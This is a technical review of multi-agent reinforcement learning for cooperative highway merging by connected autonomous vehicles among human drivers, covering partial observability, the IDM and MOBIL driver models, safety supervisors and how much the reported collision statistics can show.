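# Cooperative merging of connected autonomous vehicles among human drivers whose intentions cannot be observed

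## What a merging vehicle can and cannot observe

Cooperative merging is the coordinated entry of vehicles from an on-ramp into a stream of traffic. Connected autonomous vehicles (CAVs) are self-driving vehicles that exchange messages with one another or with roadside equipment, so they can agree on who goes first. Human-driven vehicles send no messages about their plans. In mixed traffic, where both share the road, a CAV therefore has to infer what a human driver will do from how the car moves. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion*, expect the two kinds of vehicle to coexist for the foreseeable future.

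In *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021) built a simulator with a 100 m merge lane and vehicles starting at 25 to 27 m/s (90 to 97 km/h). A car that holds this speed reaches the end of the lane in about four seconds. Each CAV picks an action every 0.2 s, so it can make roughly 20 decisions in that time.

In this example, CAV 1 is on the ramp, and Driver A, Driver B and CAV 2 are on the through lane, in that order from front to back. Drivers A and B are 45 m apart, and CAV 1 is level with the space between them. A car 5 m long in the middle of that space would have 20 m ahead and 20 m behind, each 0.8 s of travel at 25 m/s, which is tight. Driver B could slow down to make room, or CAV 1 could drop back and enter behind Driver B, in a gap that CAV 2 opens by slowing down. CAV 2 can announce that it is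 slowing, but Driver B can't, and CAV 1 can't rule out that Driver B is about to speed up.

### Range, messages and minds

CAV 1 lacks some information because its sensors have limited range, some messages arrive late or not at all, and nobody can observe a driver's intentions.

The simplest limit on what a merging vehicle can observe is sensor range. Chen and colleagues give each CAV data on the five nearest vehicles within 150 m along the road. *CARGO* (2026), a more recent merging study, keeps the distance but lowers the number to four, and *Trust-MARL* (2025) also restricts each CAV to what lies within its scan range. With a 150 m limit, a van coming up fast from 200 m behind CAV 1 is missing from the data. For each vehicle that does appear, Chen and colleagues include only a presence flag, its relative position along and across the road, and its relative speed in both directions. The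 data omit indicator lights and whether a person or a computer is driving. Liu and colleagues treat the missing distinction between CAVs and human-driven vehicles as a defect. Their design processes the two separately, because a CAV neighbour can supply its previous decision while a human-driven one supplies only its past trajectory.

Messages can also arrive late. If CAV 2's announcement takes 0.4 s to reach CAV 1, CAV 1 makes two decisions and travels 10 m before receiving it.

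*A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) reviews 200 driver models and describes the mental processes behind driving as inherently unobservable. It separates a driver's physical state (position, heading, speed) from an internal state, which includes intentions (what the driver is trying to do) and traits (which affect how the driver does it). For merging, it helps to divide intentions further by how far ahead they reach. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) makes a similar distinction between the strategic part of a lane change, which depends on the route, and the tactical part, which is preparing for the change.

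A driver's *destination* is the lane, exit or route the driver ultimately intends to take. If Driver A is heading for an exit just past the merge, the space ahead of Driver B will soon grow, and CAV 1 can merge more easily than the current positions suggest.

A *manoeuvre intention* is what a driver is about to do in the next few seconds, such as yield, hold speed or change lane. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an example from recorded traffic in which a human driver tries to merge into a gap, the car at the back of that gap does not yield, and the merging driver has to fall back into the next gap behind it. The paper describes the other car as refusing. That is a reasonable interpretation of the trajectories, but the recording shows only movements. The other driver may not have noticed anyone trying to merge.

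*Driving style* is a driver's lasting disposition, though it can change. Kesting and colleagues model a normal driver as wanting to stay 1.5 s behind the car in front, a timid driver 1.8 s and an aggressive one 1.0 s. In their model, time spent in a traffic jam can increase the desired gap by a factor of up to 1.8 over about five minutes, so a normal driver who has just crawled through a jam might want 2.7 s.

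A CAV needs to distinguish between these because they can conflict. Driver B may usually be timid but decline to yield this time because a lorry is close behind. One hard push towards a small gap may come from habitual aggression or from misjudging the distance.

A longer-range radar, or a roadside camera that relays its data, would show CAV 1 the fast van's position. Better sensors would help much less with Driver B. Even if CAV 1 measured Driver B's position and speed perfectly, a driver about to yield and one who is not can produce exactly the same measurements until one of them eases off the accelerator. In *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) removed sensor noise from their merging problem and were left with the uncertainty that comes from other drivers' internal states.

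Sensors help a little. A camera that picks up a brake light or a turned head provides evidence of a driver's intention a fraction of a second earlier, which is useful when there are only four seconds, but the vehicle still has to infer the intention from that evidence. Driver B may not have decided yet, and may decide only after CAV 1 starts to edge over. Plans can also change. The merging driver in the recording changed gaps because of what another driver did, so even a perfect reading of the first plan would have been wrong a few seconds later.

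### The merge as a decision problem

Partial observability means deciding without access to everything that affects the outcome. The standard model for a single decision-maker is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Bouton and colleagues write as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O}, T, R, O, \gamma)$. For CAV 1 alone, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the road can be in and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions CAV 1 can take. The transition model $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward $R$ scores each step with a number. $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observations CAV 1 might receive, and the observation model $O(o,s,a)$ is the probability of receiving observation $o$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

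In a Markov model, the present state and action contain everything relevant to what comes next. A state that listed only positions and speeds would not meet this condition, because Driver B's behaviour two seconds ago would still help predict what Driver B does next, even when the car's current position and speed are known. The state therefore has to include the driver's intention, but the observation leaves it out because no sensor measures it. Bouton and colleagues accordingly give each human driver a position, a speed, an acceleration and a "cooperation level", and the standard version of their merging vehicle receives its neighbours' positions and speeds but not their cooperation levels.

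When there are two CAVs, each makes decisions from its own partial view. A decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, models this situation. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it with nine symbols. Here they are for the opening merge, with actions, reward terms and numbers from Chen and colleagues' simulator.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the opening merge |
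|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb{I}$ | The agents | CAV 1 and CAV 2 |
| $\mathbb{S}$ | The states, with a probability distribution $b_0$ over starting states | Positions and speeds of all four cars, Driver A's exit, Driver B's readiness to yield, both drivers' styles |
| $\mathbb{A}_i$ | The actions open to agent $i$ | Move left, move right, cruise, speed up, slow down |
| $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$ | The probability that the agents' joint action $\mathbf{a}$ turns state $s$ into $s'$ | Vehicle physics, plus whatever Drivers A and B do |
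| $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ | One reward for the whole team | Penalties for crashing and for lingering on the ramp, credit for speed and a safe headway |
| $\mathbb{O}_i$ | The observations agent $i$ can receive | Relative positions and speeds of up to five neighbours |
| $O(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{a},s')$ | The probability of the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ once $\mathbf{a}$ has led to $s'$ | Depends on which cars are in range and whether a message gets through |
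| $\mathcal{H}$ | The number of steps | 100 steps, or 20 s |
| $\gamma$ | The discount factor | 0.99 per step |

The papers in this table do not all use the word "state" in the same way. Amato reserves it for the true underlying state and warns that some papers use it for observations. Chen and colleagues, for example, define a CAV's "state" as its list of neighbours' positions and speeds, and the state of the whole system as the combination of those lists. This definition leaves driver B's intention out of the state. If the intention exists, it is in the simulator's rule for what happens next.

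Drivers A and B are also absent from the set of agents. *CARGO* states that human-driven vehicles are not learning agents, and the other merging formulations here likewise train only the CAVs. A Dec-POMDP also could not include Driver B as an agent, because it requires all agents to have the same reward and Driver B does not share the CAVs' reward. Brown and colleagues use a broader model, the partially observable stochastic game, in which every driver is an agent with an internal state and a way of choosing actions. Merging studies mostly take the simpler approach of including the humans in $T$, as part of the environment to which the CAVs adapt.

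The reward determines what the CAVs learn to avoid. Chen and colleagues add up four terms, with weights of 200 for a collision, 4 for headway, 4 for delay on the ramp and 1 for speed. The delay penalty peaks at the end of the ramp. Counting only the collision and delay terms, one collision reduces the reward as much as standing at the very end of the ramp for 50 steps, or ten seconds. *CARGO* sums the rewards of all the CAVs into a team reward, which fits the Dec-POMDP definition. Chen and colleagues instead average each CAV's reward with those of its neighbours, so that a CAV is not penalised for a crash it had nothing to do with. Strictly speaking, that makes the problem a stochastic game, but it does not change what a CAV can observe.

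A *policy* is the rule that turns information into action, and in this field it is usually a neural network. In Amato's definition, each agent's policy takes the agent's whole history of actions and observations as input, but many systems use only the latest observation. Amato cautions that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than ones with memory. In a merge, for example, a snapshot of Driver B at 25 m/s is the same whether Driver B was going 27 m/s or 23 m/s a second ago. But Bouton and colleagues note that policies without memory often compete well.

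The *belief*, a probability distribution over what the agent cannot observe, is a middle option between the full history and a single snapshot. CAV 1 might assign a probability of 0.6 to Driver B yielding, and update it by Bayes' rule as Driver B's speed changes. A policy can take this belief as its input. With two CAVs, the belief is not quite enough, because CAV 1's best move also depends on what CAV 2 has observed and how it will respond.

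Nobody solves these problems exactly at realistic size. Suppose each CAV has five actions and two possible observations, "Driver B is slowing" and "Driver B is not". Over five decisions, which is one second of driving, Amato's counting formula gives 31 possible observation histories. Each CAV then has $5^{31}$ possible policies, and the pair has $5^{62}$ joint policies, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

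Researchers therefore turn to multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents drive through the merge thousands of times (about 20,000 in Chen and colleagues' training runs), and an algorithm adjusts their policies towards actions that brought more reward than expected. In the common actor-critic form, one network, the actor, is the policy, and a second, the critic, provides the expected reward by estimating how much is still to come.

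A critic is needed only during training. In *centralised training, decentralised execution*, it may therefore use information from all agents, while each actor receives only what its own vehicle would have on the road. Liu and colleagues train CAVs for a congested merge this way, with a critic that takes in the global state and actors that take in local observations. Amato allows training to use any available information, including the true state. In a simulator, this could even include Driver B's readiness to yield, which the programmer specified, though the actor would still not receive it.

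### The models that play the human

In simulation, a CAV learns about human drivers only from the models that control the human-driven cars. The two most common are the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which controls speed and following distance, and MOBIL, which determines lane changes.

The IDM comes from Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, who wanted to reproduce jams on German motorways. It gives a car's acceleration $\dot v$ from its speed $v$, its gap $s$ to the car in front, and the rate $\Delta v$ at which it is closing in. In the version that Kesting and colleagues present,

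$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

On an empty road the last term in the bracket vanishes, and the driver accelerates at up to $a$ until reaching the desired speed $v_0$. With a car ahead, that term grows as the actual gap shrinks relative to the desired gap $s^*$, and the driver brakes harder. The desired gap consists of a minimum distance at standstill $s_0$, the distance covered in the desired time gap $T$, and an allowance for closing in on a slower car, which depends on the driver's comfortable deceleration $b$.

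Suppose CAV 1 enters 20 m ahead of Driver B, with both cars at 25 m/s. The formula gives very different reactions for the three kinds of car driver whose parameters Kesting and colleagues list.

| Driver B's style | Desired speed | Desired time gap | Standstill distance | Braking when CAV 1 enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 100 km/h | 1.8 s | 4 m | 5.7 m/s² |
| Normal | 120 km/h | 1.5 s | 2 m | 4.5 m/s² |
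| Aggressive | 140 km/h | 1.0 s | 1 m | 1.7 m/s² |

The aggressive driver brakes least because aggression in the IDM means being comfortable at a short distance from the car ahead. The model's only input from other traffic is the car ahead in the same lane, so it cannot represent a driver letting someone in or refusing to. Until CAV 1 crosses the line, Driver B responds only to Driver A. The IDM has parameters for driving style but none for destination or intention to yield. Bouton and colleagues had to add a cooperation level to get drivers who brake for a car still on the ramp, and they concede that the result might not represent precisely how people behave.

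MOBIL stands for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". Put a human driver in CAV 1's seat, and MOBIL asks two things before allowing the move. The safety test is whether the new follower would have to brake harder than a set limit, typically 4 m/s². In the example above, the move passes if Driver B is aggressive and fails if Driver B is normal or timid, so the answer depends on whose parameters the program feeds into the formula. The other test is whether the change is worth it:

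$$g_c + p\,(g_n + g_o) \ge \Delta a_{\mathrm{th}}.$$

Each $g$ is one car's gain from the lane change, defined as its acceleration afterwards minus its acceleration now. A car-following model such as the IDM gives both accelerations. A car that would have to brake harder has a negative gain. The subscript $c$ marks the car that is changing lane, $n$ its new follower and $o$ its old one. The threshold $\Delta a_{\mathrm{th}}$ (typically 0.1 m/s²) prevents lane changes for trivial gains. The politeness factor $p$, another aspect of driving style, sets how much other cars' braking counts, from not at all at $p=0$ to as much as the driver's own at $p=1$. Kesting and colleagues apply this incentive test to optional lane changes. On a ramp that is about to end, the driver has to change lane anyway, so the decision depends mainly on the safety test.

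Data for checking how well these models represent human lane changes are limited. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, fitted several car-following models to drone recordings of about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways. They did not fit the lane-change model MOBIL because the recordings contain only about 14,000 lane changes, of which 5,600 are completed within the filmed stretch. Instead, they kept the textbook values and varied them at random from driver to driver.

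The IDM is poorly suited to counting crashes because Treiber and colleagues designed it to be free of collisions. The simulated car brakes as hard as the formula gives, even when a real car could not. If a car cuts in 12.5 m ahead of a normal driver at 25 m/s, the result is 13 m/s², more than the tyres of an ordinary car can deliver. A simulator may cap that figure, but the modelled driver still never looks away or misjudges a speed, and reacts without delay. Kesting and colleagues themselves warn that traffic models of this type assume rational drivers programmed to avoid collisions, and that crashes in such simulations have no explanatory or predictive power.

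## A shared policy with no model of human intentions

A merging system can respond to the positions and speeds of nearby cars without estimating anyone's intentions, and leave a separate module to block dangerous moves. Chen and colleagues took this approach in 2021, in what they believed was the first use of multi-agent reinforcement learning for highway on-ramp merging. In their densest simulated traffic, the finished system had no collisions in testing.

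### One network for every CAV

Every CAV runs the same neural network, which takes in the neighbours' relative positions and speeds and outputs a probability for each of the five actions. A conventional controller then works out the steering and throttle. Because the network is shared, the number of CAVs can change from one merge to the next without retraining, and experience from cars on both the ramp and the through lane trains the same policy.

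The inputs to CAV 1's network contain neither history nor vehicle type, so it would return the same probabilities if Driver B and CAV 2 swapped positions and speeds.

Before the network picks an action, a mask removes the impossible ones, such as turning left from the leftmost lane or speeding up at the maximum speed. The mask does not remove actions that would cause a collision, so avoiding other vehicles depends on the reward and the safety supervisor.

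The reward for one CAV at one step is

$$r = 200\,r_c + r_s + 4\,r_h + 4\,r_m .$$

The collision term $r_c$ is −1 in a crash and 0 otherwise. The speed term $r_s$ rises from 0 at 10 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s. The headway term is $r_h = \log(d/1.2v)$, where $d$ is the distance to the car ahead and $v$ is the CAV's speed, so it is zero at a headway of 1.2 s and negative below that. The ramp term is $r_m = -\exp(-(x-L)^2/10L)$, where $x$ is the distance covered on a ramp of length $L$.

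At 25 m/s, a CAV receives a reward of −1.6 per step for following at 20 m and +1.6 for following at 45 m. On a 100 m ramp, the ramp penalty is only 0.3 per step at the halfway point, but it rises to 2.7 with 20 m left and to 4 at the end.

These reward terms alone give CAV 2 no reason to help CAV 1. Slowing from 25 to 22 m/s lowers CAV 2's speed reward by 0.15 per step, and only CAV 1 benefits. Averaging rewards among neighbours gives CAV 2 a reason to help. If CAV 1 is stuck at the end of the ramp and the two CAVs are each other's only CAV neighbours, they share the penalty of 4 equally. CAV 2's share is 2, much more than the 0.15 per step it loses by opening a gap.

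Chen and colleagues compared this local reward with one averaged over all the CAVs. The global version did reasonably well in light traffic, but in the densest setting its evaluation reward stayed below zero. With up to six CAVs on the road, it is hard to tell from a shared average which car's action caused the result.

The trained cars cooperate. In one sequence that Chen and colleagues describe, two CAVs coordinate a merge without needing an explicit agreement. The CAV in the through lane starts to slow 5 s into the run, and the one on the ramp speeds up and merges in front of it by 7.4 s. The through-lane car keeps its speed low until the gap has grown and is accelerating again by 10 s.

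### How the safety supervisor works

The network chooses actions at random according to its probabilities, so even a well-trained policy sometimes picks a bad one. In every 0.2 s step, the safety supervisor uses the following procedure to check each proposed action before the car carries it out.

1. It ranks the CAVs by urgency. A CAV on the merge lane gets 0.5 points, plus the fraction of the ramp it has already used. Every CAV also gets $-\log(d/1.2v)$, the headway term with its sign reversed, so that close following raises the score. A tiny random number breaks ties.
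2. It takes the CAV with the highest score and predicts that car's path over the next $n$ steps, assuming it carries out the proposed action. It also predicts the paths of the neighbours. For human-driven vehicles it uses the IDM and MOBIL, and for CAVs still waiting to be checked it assumes that they repeat their last action.
3. If no two paths come closer than a set distance, the proposed action stands. Otherwise the supervisor tries the other valid actions and picks the one whose smallest predicted safety margin is largest. For a lane change, the margin is the distance to the nearest car ahead or behind in both lanes. For the other actions, it is the distance to the car ahead.
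4. It fixes that CAV's path and moves to the next CAV on the list, which now has to fit around the paths already approved.

Suppose CAV 1 is halfway along the ramp with a headway of exactly 1.2 s, and CAV 2 is 20 m behind Driver B at 25 m/s. CAV 1 scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.0 and CAV 2 scores 0.4, so the supervisor checks CAV 1 first. If CAV 1's network proposes moving left, the supervisor predicts how Driver B will brake in response and assumes that CAV 2 continues as before. Once the supervisor approves the move, CAV 2 has to plan around it. Ramp cars don't always come first, because if CAV 2 were only 5 m behind Driver B, it would score 1.8 and be checked before CAV 1.

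Checking the cars one at a time saves a lot of computation. Six CAVs with five actions each have 15,625 joint actions, but the sequential method requires checking no more than 30 individual ones. Chen and colleagues report that a decision with eight steps of prediction took about 28 ms in dense traffic, well within the 200 ms between actions.

They envisage the supervisor running at a roadside station that observes the human-driven vehicles, receives each CAV's proposed action and returns an approved one. The complete system is therefore less decentralised than the policy, because each network acts on its own car's observations but every action goes through one central computer. The 28 ms excludes the time messages take to travel to the station and back.

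The supervisor also runs during training. When it replaces an action, the replacement and its reward go into the training data. The supervisor speeds up learning by preventing many of the early crashes that would otherwise cut training runs short.

### Why looking further ahead made things worse

Chen and colleagues tested three traffic densities on a 520 m road. The easy setting had one to three CAVs and one to three human-driven vehicles, the medium setting had two to four of each, and the hard setting had four to six CAVs and three to five human-driven vehicles. For the hard setting, they started from policies already trained in lighter traffic, which raised the average speed during training from 18 to 22 m/s.

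The collision rates below are shares of test runs. The easy setting had no collisions with or without the supervisor.

| Steps predicted | Time ahead | Collision rate, medium | Collision rate, hard | Average speed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | – | 0.07 | 0.16 | 21.7 m/s |
| 3 | 0.6 s | 0.03 | 0.14 | 22.5 m/s |
| 6 | 1.2 s | 0.01 | 0.03 | 22.6 m/s |
| 7 | 1.4 s | 0 | 0 | 22.6 m/s |
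| 8 | 1.6 s | 0 | 0 | 22.7 m/s |
| 9 | 1.8 s | 0 | 0 | 23.0 m/s |
| 10 | 2.0 s | 0 | 0.03 | 22.5 m/s |
| 12 | 2.4 s | 0 | 0.05 | 21.3 m/s |
| 14 | 2.8 s | 0.01 | 0.05 | 21.8 m/s |

Three steps are too few because they give only 0.6 s of warning before impact, and even a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 0.8 s to lose 5 m/s of closing speed.

The rise from ten steps onwards is less obvious. Chen and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty about the human-driven vehicles, which grows with the length of the prediction. If a predicted acceleration is wrong by a constant amount $e$, the predicted position is wrong by $\tfrac{1}{2}et^2$ after $t$ seconds. Predicting 2.8 s ahead instead of 1.6 s therefore triples the position error.

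The method of choosing a replacement makes this worse. The supervisor compares actions by their smallest predicted margin, so a distance forecast for 2.8 s ahead counts as much as one for 0.2 s ahead. Suppose that over eight steps, slowing down keeps at least 9 m clear and cruising keeps 7 m, so the supervisor chooses slowing down. If a 14-step prediction then shows slowing down leading to a 5 m gap at the last step, the supervisor switches to cruising. The car loses 2 m of fairly certain clearance because of a forecast that may be wrong and that the supervisor could have revisited several times before it mattered.

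The other CAVs also cause errors. The supervisor assumes that an unchecked CAV repeats its last action, but that CAV will make a new decision every 0.2 s. If the supervisor predicts that CAV 2 will keep braking at 2 m/s² and it stops braking instead, the predicted position is off by 2.6 m after 1.6 s and by 7.8 m after 2.8 s. Chen and colleagues did not test this effect separately, so we can't tell from their results how much of the deterioration comes from human drivers.

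### Comparison with other methods

The same study compares the system with three other learning methods and with model predictive control (MPC). MPC plans a path by optimisation, carries out the first part and then plans again. Of the learning methods, multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) matters most for later work. It is an actor-critic method that limits how much each training update can change the policy.

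| Method | Collision rate, easy | Collision rate, medium | Collision rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| MAA2C | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| MAACKTR | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| MAPPO | 0 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Chen and colleagues, no supervisor | 0 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Chen and colleagues, eight-step supervisor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the system in the last row has the supervisor, so its results are not directly comparable with the others. Without the supervisor, its policy crashes more often than MAPPO in medium traffic and about as often as MAACKTR in hard traffic. The three other learners also trained on the global reward, which had already failed in the hard setting with Chen and colleagues' network. MAPPO with a local reward and the same supervisor might have done just as well, but the study does not include that combination. *MAPPO-PIS* (2024) later used MAPPO for merging in mixed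 traffic and added shared intentions.

MPC's 0.40 needs similar care. This controller also predicted human drivers with the IDM and MOBIL, so having the right driver model was not enough to prevent crashes. Chen and colleagues blame the noise and the differences between the controller's model of vehicle motion and the simulator's. But their controller has hard constraints only on acceleration and steering. It treats collision avoidance as one cost among several, which the optimiser can trade against speed. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this controller than against MPC in general.

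The policy also needs its own caution, even with the supervisor. In medium traffic, Chen and colleagues varied the collision weight in the reward. The collision rate was 0.1 at a weight of 10 and zero at weights of 100 and above. The supervisor was probably running throughout this test, because the result at the usual weight of 200 (no collisions at 24.08 m/s) is identical to the result with an eight-step supervisor, while the result without one was a collision rate of 0.07 at 20.30 m/s. If so, a policy with too little aversion to crashing still crashed in a tenth of runs with the supervisor in place. This can happen because the supervisor picks the best action available, and sometimes every available action is bad.

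### Zero collisions in about 90 runs

Chen and colleagues tested each trained system "over 3 random seeds for 30 epochs", where an epoch is one run through the merge. That makes 90 runs if each seed had 30. The reported rates support this reading, since the table contains rates of 0.01 and a single crash in 30 runs would give 0.03.

If the true chance of a crash is $p$ per run, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce such a streak 5% of the time is approximately

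$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report operations without complications, and gave it as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for $n$ above 30.

For 90 runs the limit is 3.3%, so the hard-traffic result is compatible with a crash in one run out of 30. If the three seeds are three separately trained policies, each policy has only 30 runs without a crash, and its limit is about 10%. Choosing the best horizon from the same results makes these limits slightly too low.

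The supervisor's benefit is still clear. A rate of 0.16 means about 14 or 15 crashes in 90 runs, and a fall from there to zero is very unlikely to be luck. The difference between nine and ten steps is less certain. There were only three crashes, all at ten steps, and that would happen about one time in eight even if the two horizons were equally safe. The evidence is stronger when the longer horizons are grouped. Ten, twelve and fourteen steps together had roughly a dozen crashes in 270 runs, against none in 270 for seven, eight and nine. So safety probably does deteriorate at longer horizons, but it isn't clear from these data where that starts.

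More runs would have taken little computing time. Each run lasts 100 steps, so at 28 ms per decision the supervisor needs about 2.8 s of computing per run. For 3,000 runs it would have needed less than two and a half hours, and if none had ended in a crash, the limit would have dropped to 0.1%. *Connected and Automated Vehicles in Mixed-Traffic* (2023) reports 5,000 simulations of a simpler merge between a CAV and a human-driven vehicle. That many runs without a crash would give a limit of 0.06%.

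### A supervisor that contains the simulated driver

All these limits apply only to merges in the same simulator, with the same simulated drivers. The more serious objection is that the supervisor predicts human drivers with the same models that control them. The only difference is 5% random noise on the drivers' acceleration and steering.

The drivers are also nearly identical. Chen and colleagues adapted the open-source simulator highway-env and used its default settings. The current version of that code, Farama's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior*, gives every standard driver a desired time gap of 1.5 s and a maximum acceleration or braking of 6 m/s². As *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out, the typical IDM and MOBIL parameters "simulate just one behavior".

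Suppose CAV 1 merges 10 m ahead of Driver B, who is travelling at 25 m/s and closing at 5 m/s. With these settings, the simulated Driver B brakes immediately at the maximum rate. After 1.6 s the gap is still about 10 m, which the supervisor predicts correctly because it uses the same formula. Noise of 5% on the braking would change Driver B's position by less than 0.4 m. But a real driver who was looking at a mirror and did not brake in that time would be 2 m behind CAV 1 and still closing. The prediction would then be wrong by nearly 8 m, about twenty times the error from the noise.

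The 5% noise therefore tests small deviations from a known driver, but not a wrong assumption about the kind of driver, which is the problem CAV 1 faces on a real ramp. Chen and colleagues could have tested this simply by giving the simulated drivers slower reactions or a different desired gap while leaving the supervisor's model unchanged, but they did not report such a test.

There is evidence that the human model affects safety. In *Connected and Automated Vehicles in Mixed-Traffic*, the CAV uses MPC with a learned model to predict the human driver's behavior, and the simulated humans vary in driving style. The controller was safer when this model was trained on data collected with a "safe" strategy than when it was trained on data collected with an "exploratory" one.

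The simulated humans also merge cautiously. In the current highway-env code, the braking limit in MOBIL's safety test is 2 m/s², half the typical value. A car merging at 25 m/s needs about 53 m of clear road behind it to pass the test if the follower is travelling at the same speed and is already at its desired speed. The whole gap between Drivers A and B in the opening example is 45 m, so a simulated human in CAV 1's place would never take it. The tests will therefore have contained few, if any, human drivers forcing their way in front of a CAV.

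This matters more because the simulated human drivers do not become more determined towards the end of the ramp. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that MOBIL is unsuitable for on-ramps because it does not account for the lane ending. As a result, some human-driven vehicles stay on the ramp longer than they should. A real driver with 30 m of ramp left will often accept a gap that looked too small 50 m earlier, or stop abruptly, but the CAVs never encountered drivers who reacted to the end of the ramp in this way.

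The open-source traffic simulator SUMO does model this. In Erdmann's *Lane-Changing Model in SUMO*, drivers plan lane changes around their route. If we ignore an allowance for traffic density, a change to the left becomes urgent when the end of the lane is less than ten seconds of travel away for each lane the driver has to cross. At 25 m/s, that is 250 m for one lane, so a SUMO driver would treat the lane change as urgent along the whole of Chen and colleagues' 100 m ramp.

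### Separating humans from machines

Liu and colleagues revisited this design in March 2026 and changed most of its parts. They used SUMO, where simulated human drivers have advance information that a lane is about to end, and gave those drivers aggressive, normal and cautious styles. Their task also differs, because vehicles merge without an on-ramp, on a 1.3 km road that loses 25% of its lanes in one place and 50% in another.

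Their network is built on MAPPO. Each CAV receives data on the six closest vehicles in its own and adjacent lanes, this time including vehicle type. The network has separate parts for CAVs and human-driven vehicles, and both use attention to learn how much weight to give each neighbour. A memory unit carries information from one step to the next, which Chen and colleagues' policy could not do.

The critic receives the global state and a graph linking adjacent vehicles. The graph is meant to help it estimate how a local action, such as one CAV letting another in, affects traffic as a whole.

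The reward weights each CAV's own reward $r_i$ in proportion to $\exp(-r_i/\tau)$, so the CAVs doing worst count most. If two CAVs have rewards of −1 and 0, the worse-off car gets 62% of the weight at $\tau = 2$, where training starts, and practically all of it from halfway through training, when $\tau$ reaches 0.05. Keeping $\tau$ at 0.05 from the beginning made training unstable, apparently because the policy had to handle the hardest situations before it had learned basic coordination.

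The most relevant change is to the safety check, where Liu and colleagues replace the multi-step prediction with rules based on the gap and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Depending on how low these are, the check cancels a lane change, slows the car during the lane change, forces it to brake or stops it from accelerating. At the next step, the network receives both the action it proposed and the one the car carried out.

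This check uses no driver model, so it cannot benefit from matching the simulator. However, it assumes that the cars keep their current speeds. With a 10 m gap and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the time to collision is 2 s. If the driver behind then accelerates at 2 m/s², the cars collide after 1.5 s.

Liu and colleagues trained the policy with 25 vehicles, ten of them CAVs, and tested it on a new road layout with different mixes of traffic. They counted safety-critical events, which include collisions, emergency braking, very small gaps and very short times to collision. The percentages are multiples of one vehicle's share of the traffic, so they appear to be shares of vehicles and are not comparable with the collision rates above. "Rule-based CAVs" are SUMO's built-in cooperative vehicles.

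| Lanes lost | Vehicles (share of CAVs) | Events, humans only | Events, rule-based CAVs | Events, Liu and colleagues | Average speed, humans only → Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30 (0.3) | 8.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 15.2 → 18.5 m/s |
| 25% | 40 (0.2) | 8.0% | 15.0% | 0% | 15.0 → 17.2 m/s |
| 50% | 25 (0.4), more aggressive drivers | 9.2% | 3.2% | 8.0% | 12.7 → 15.9 m/s |
| 50% | 30 (0.3) | 20.0% | 20.3% | 20.0% | 9.3 → 14.4 m/s |
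| 50% | 40 (0.2) | 19.0% | 16.0% | 8.8% | 8.4 → 12.7 m/s |

When the road lost a quarter of its lanes, the full system had no safety-critical events in any of the six traffic mixes. It performed worse at the tighter bottleneck. Traffic there moved much faster than with human drivers alone, but with 30 vehicles the share involved in safety-critical events was no lower. With more aggressive drivers, SUMO's rule-based CAVs had fewer than half as many events as the learned policy and were only 0.9 m/s slower.

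The zeros again come from few runs. Liu and colleagues do not state how many, but several of their averages have a standard deviation exactly twice the mean, such as 2.00 ± 4.00%, which is the pattern one bad run out of five produces. If there were five runs per traffic mix, seeing no events in a mix is still compatible with events in as many as 45% of runs. (This figure uses the exact formula because the rule of three is inaccurate for so few runs.) Pooling the six mixes lowers the limit to about 10%.

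It is also hard to tell how much treating humans and CAVs separately contributed. Adding the new actor to plain MAPPO reduced collisions during training, but that actor comes with the memory unit and the safety rules as well as the two attention networks. Liu and colleagues also trained the full system without the safety rules, and its collision rate fell more slowly and less steadily, but they did not include that version in the tables of test results.

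The network might pick up signs of Driver B's readiness to yield from the recorded trajectory, but it outputs only an action, with no probability of yielding to compare with what Driver B went on to do. It may also have little to learn about yielding from the simulated drivers. In the SUMO model as Erdmann describes it, a driver moving left can make the car behind slow down only when travelling faster than 27 m/s, and the speed limit on Liu and colleagues' road is 25 m/s. Unless later versions of SUMO changed that rule, a driver in the left lane would rarely do more than ease off slightly to let someone in.

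## Estimating whether a driver will yield

In 2019, Bouton and colleagues built a self-driving car that estimates whether each nearby driver is the kind who yields and uses that estimate as an input to its merging policy. The car has no CAV partner to open a gap, so in the tightest traffic it can merge only if a human lets it in.

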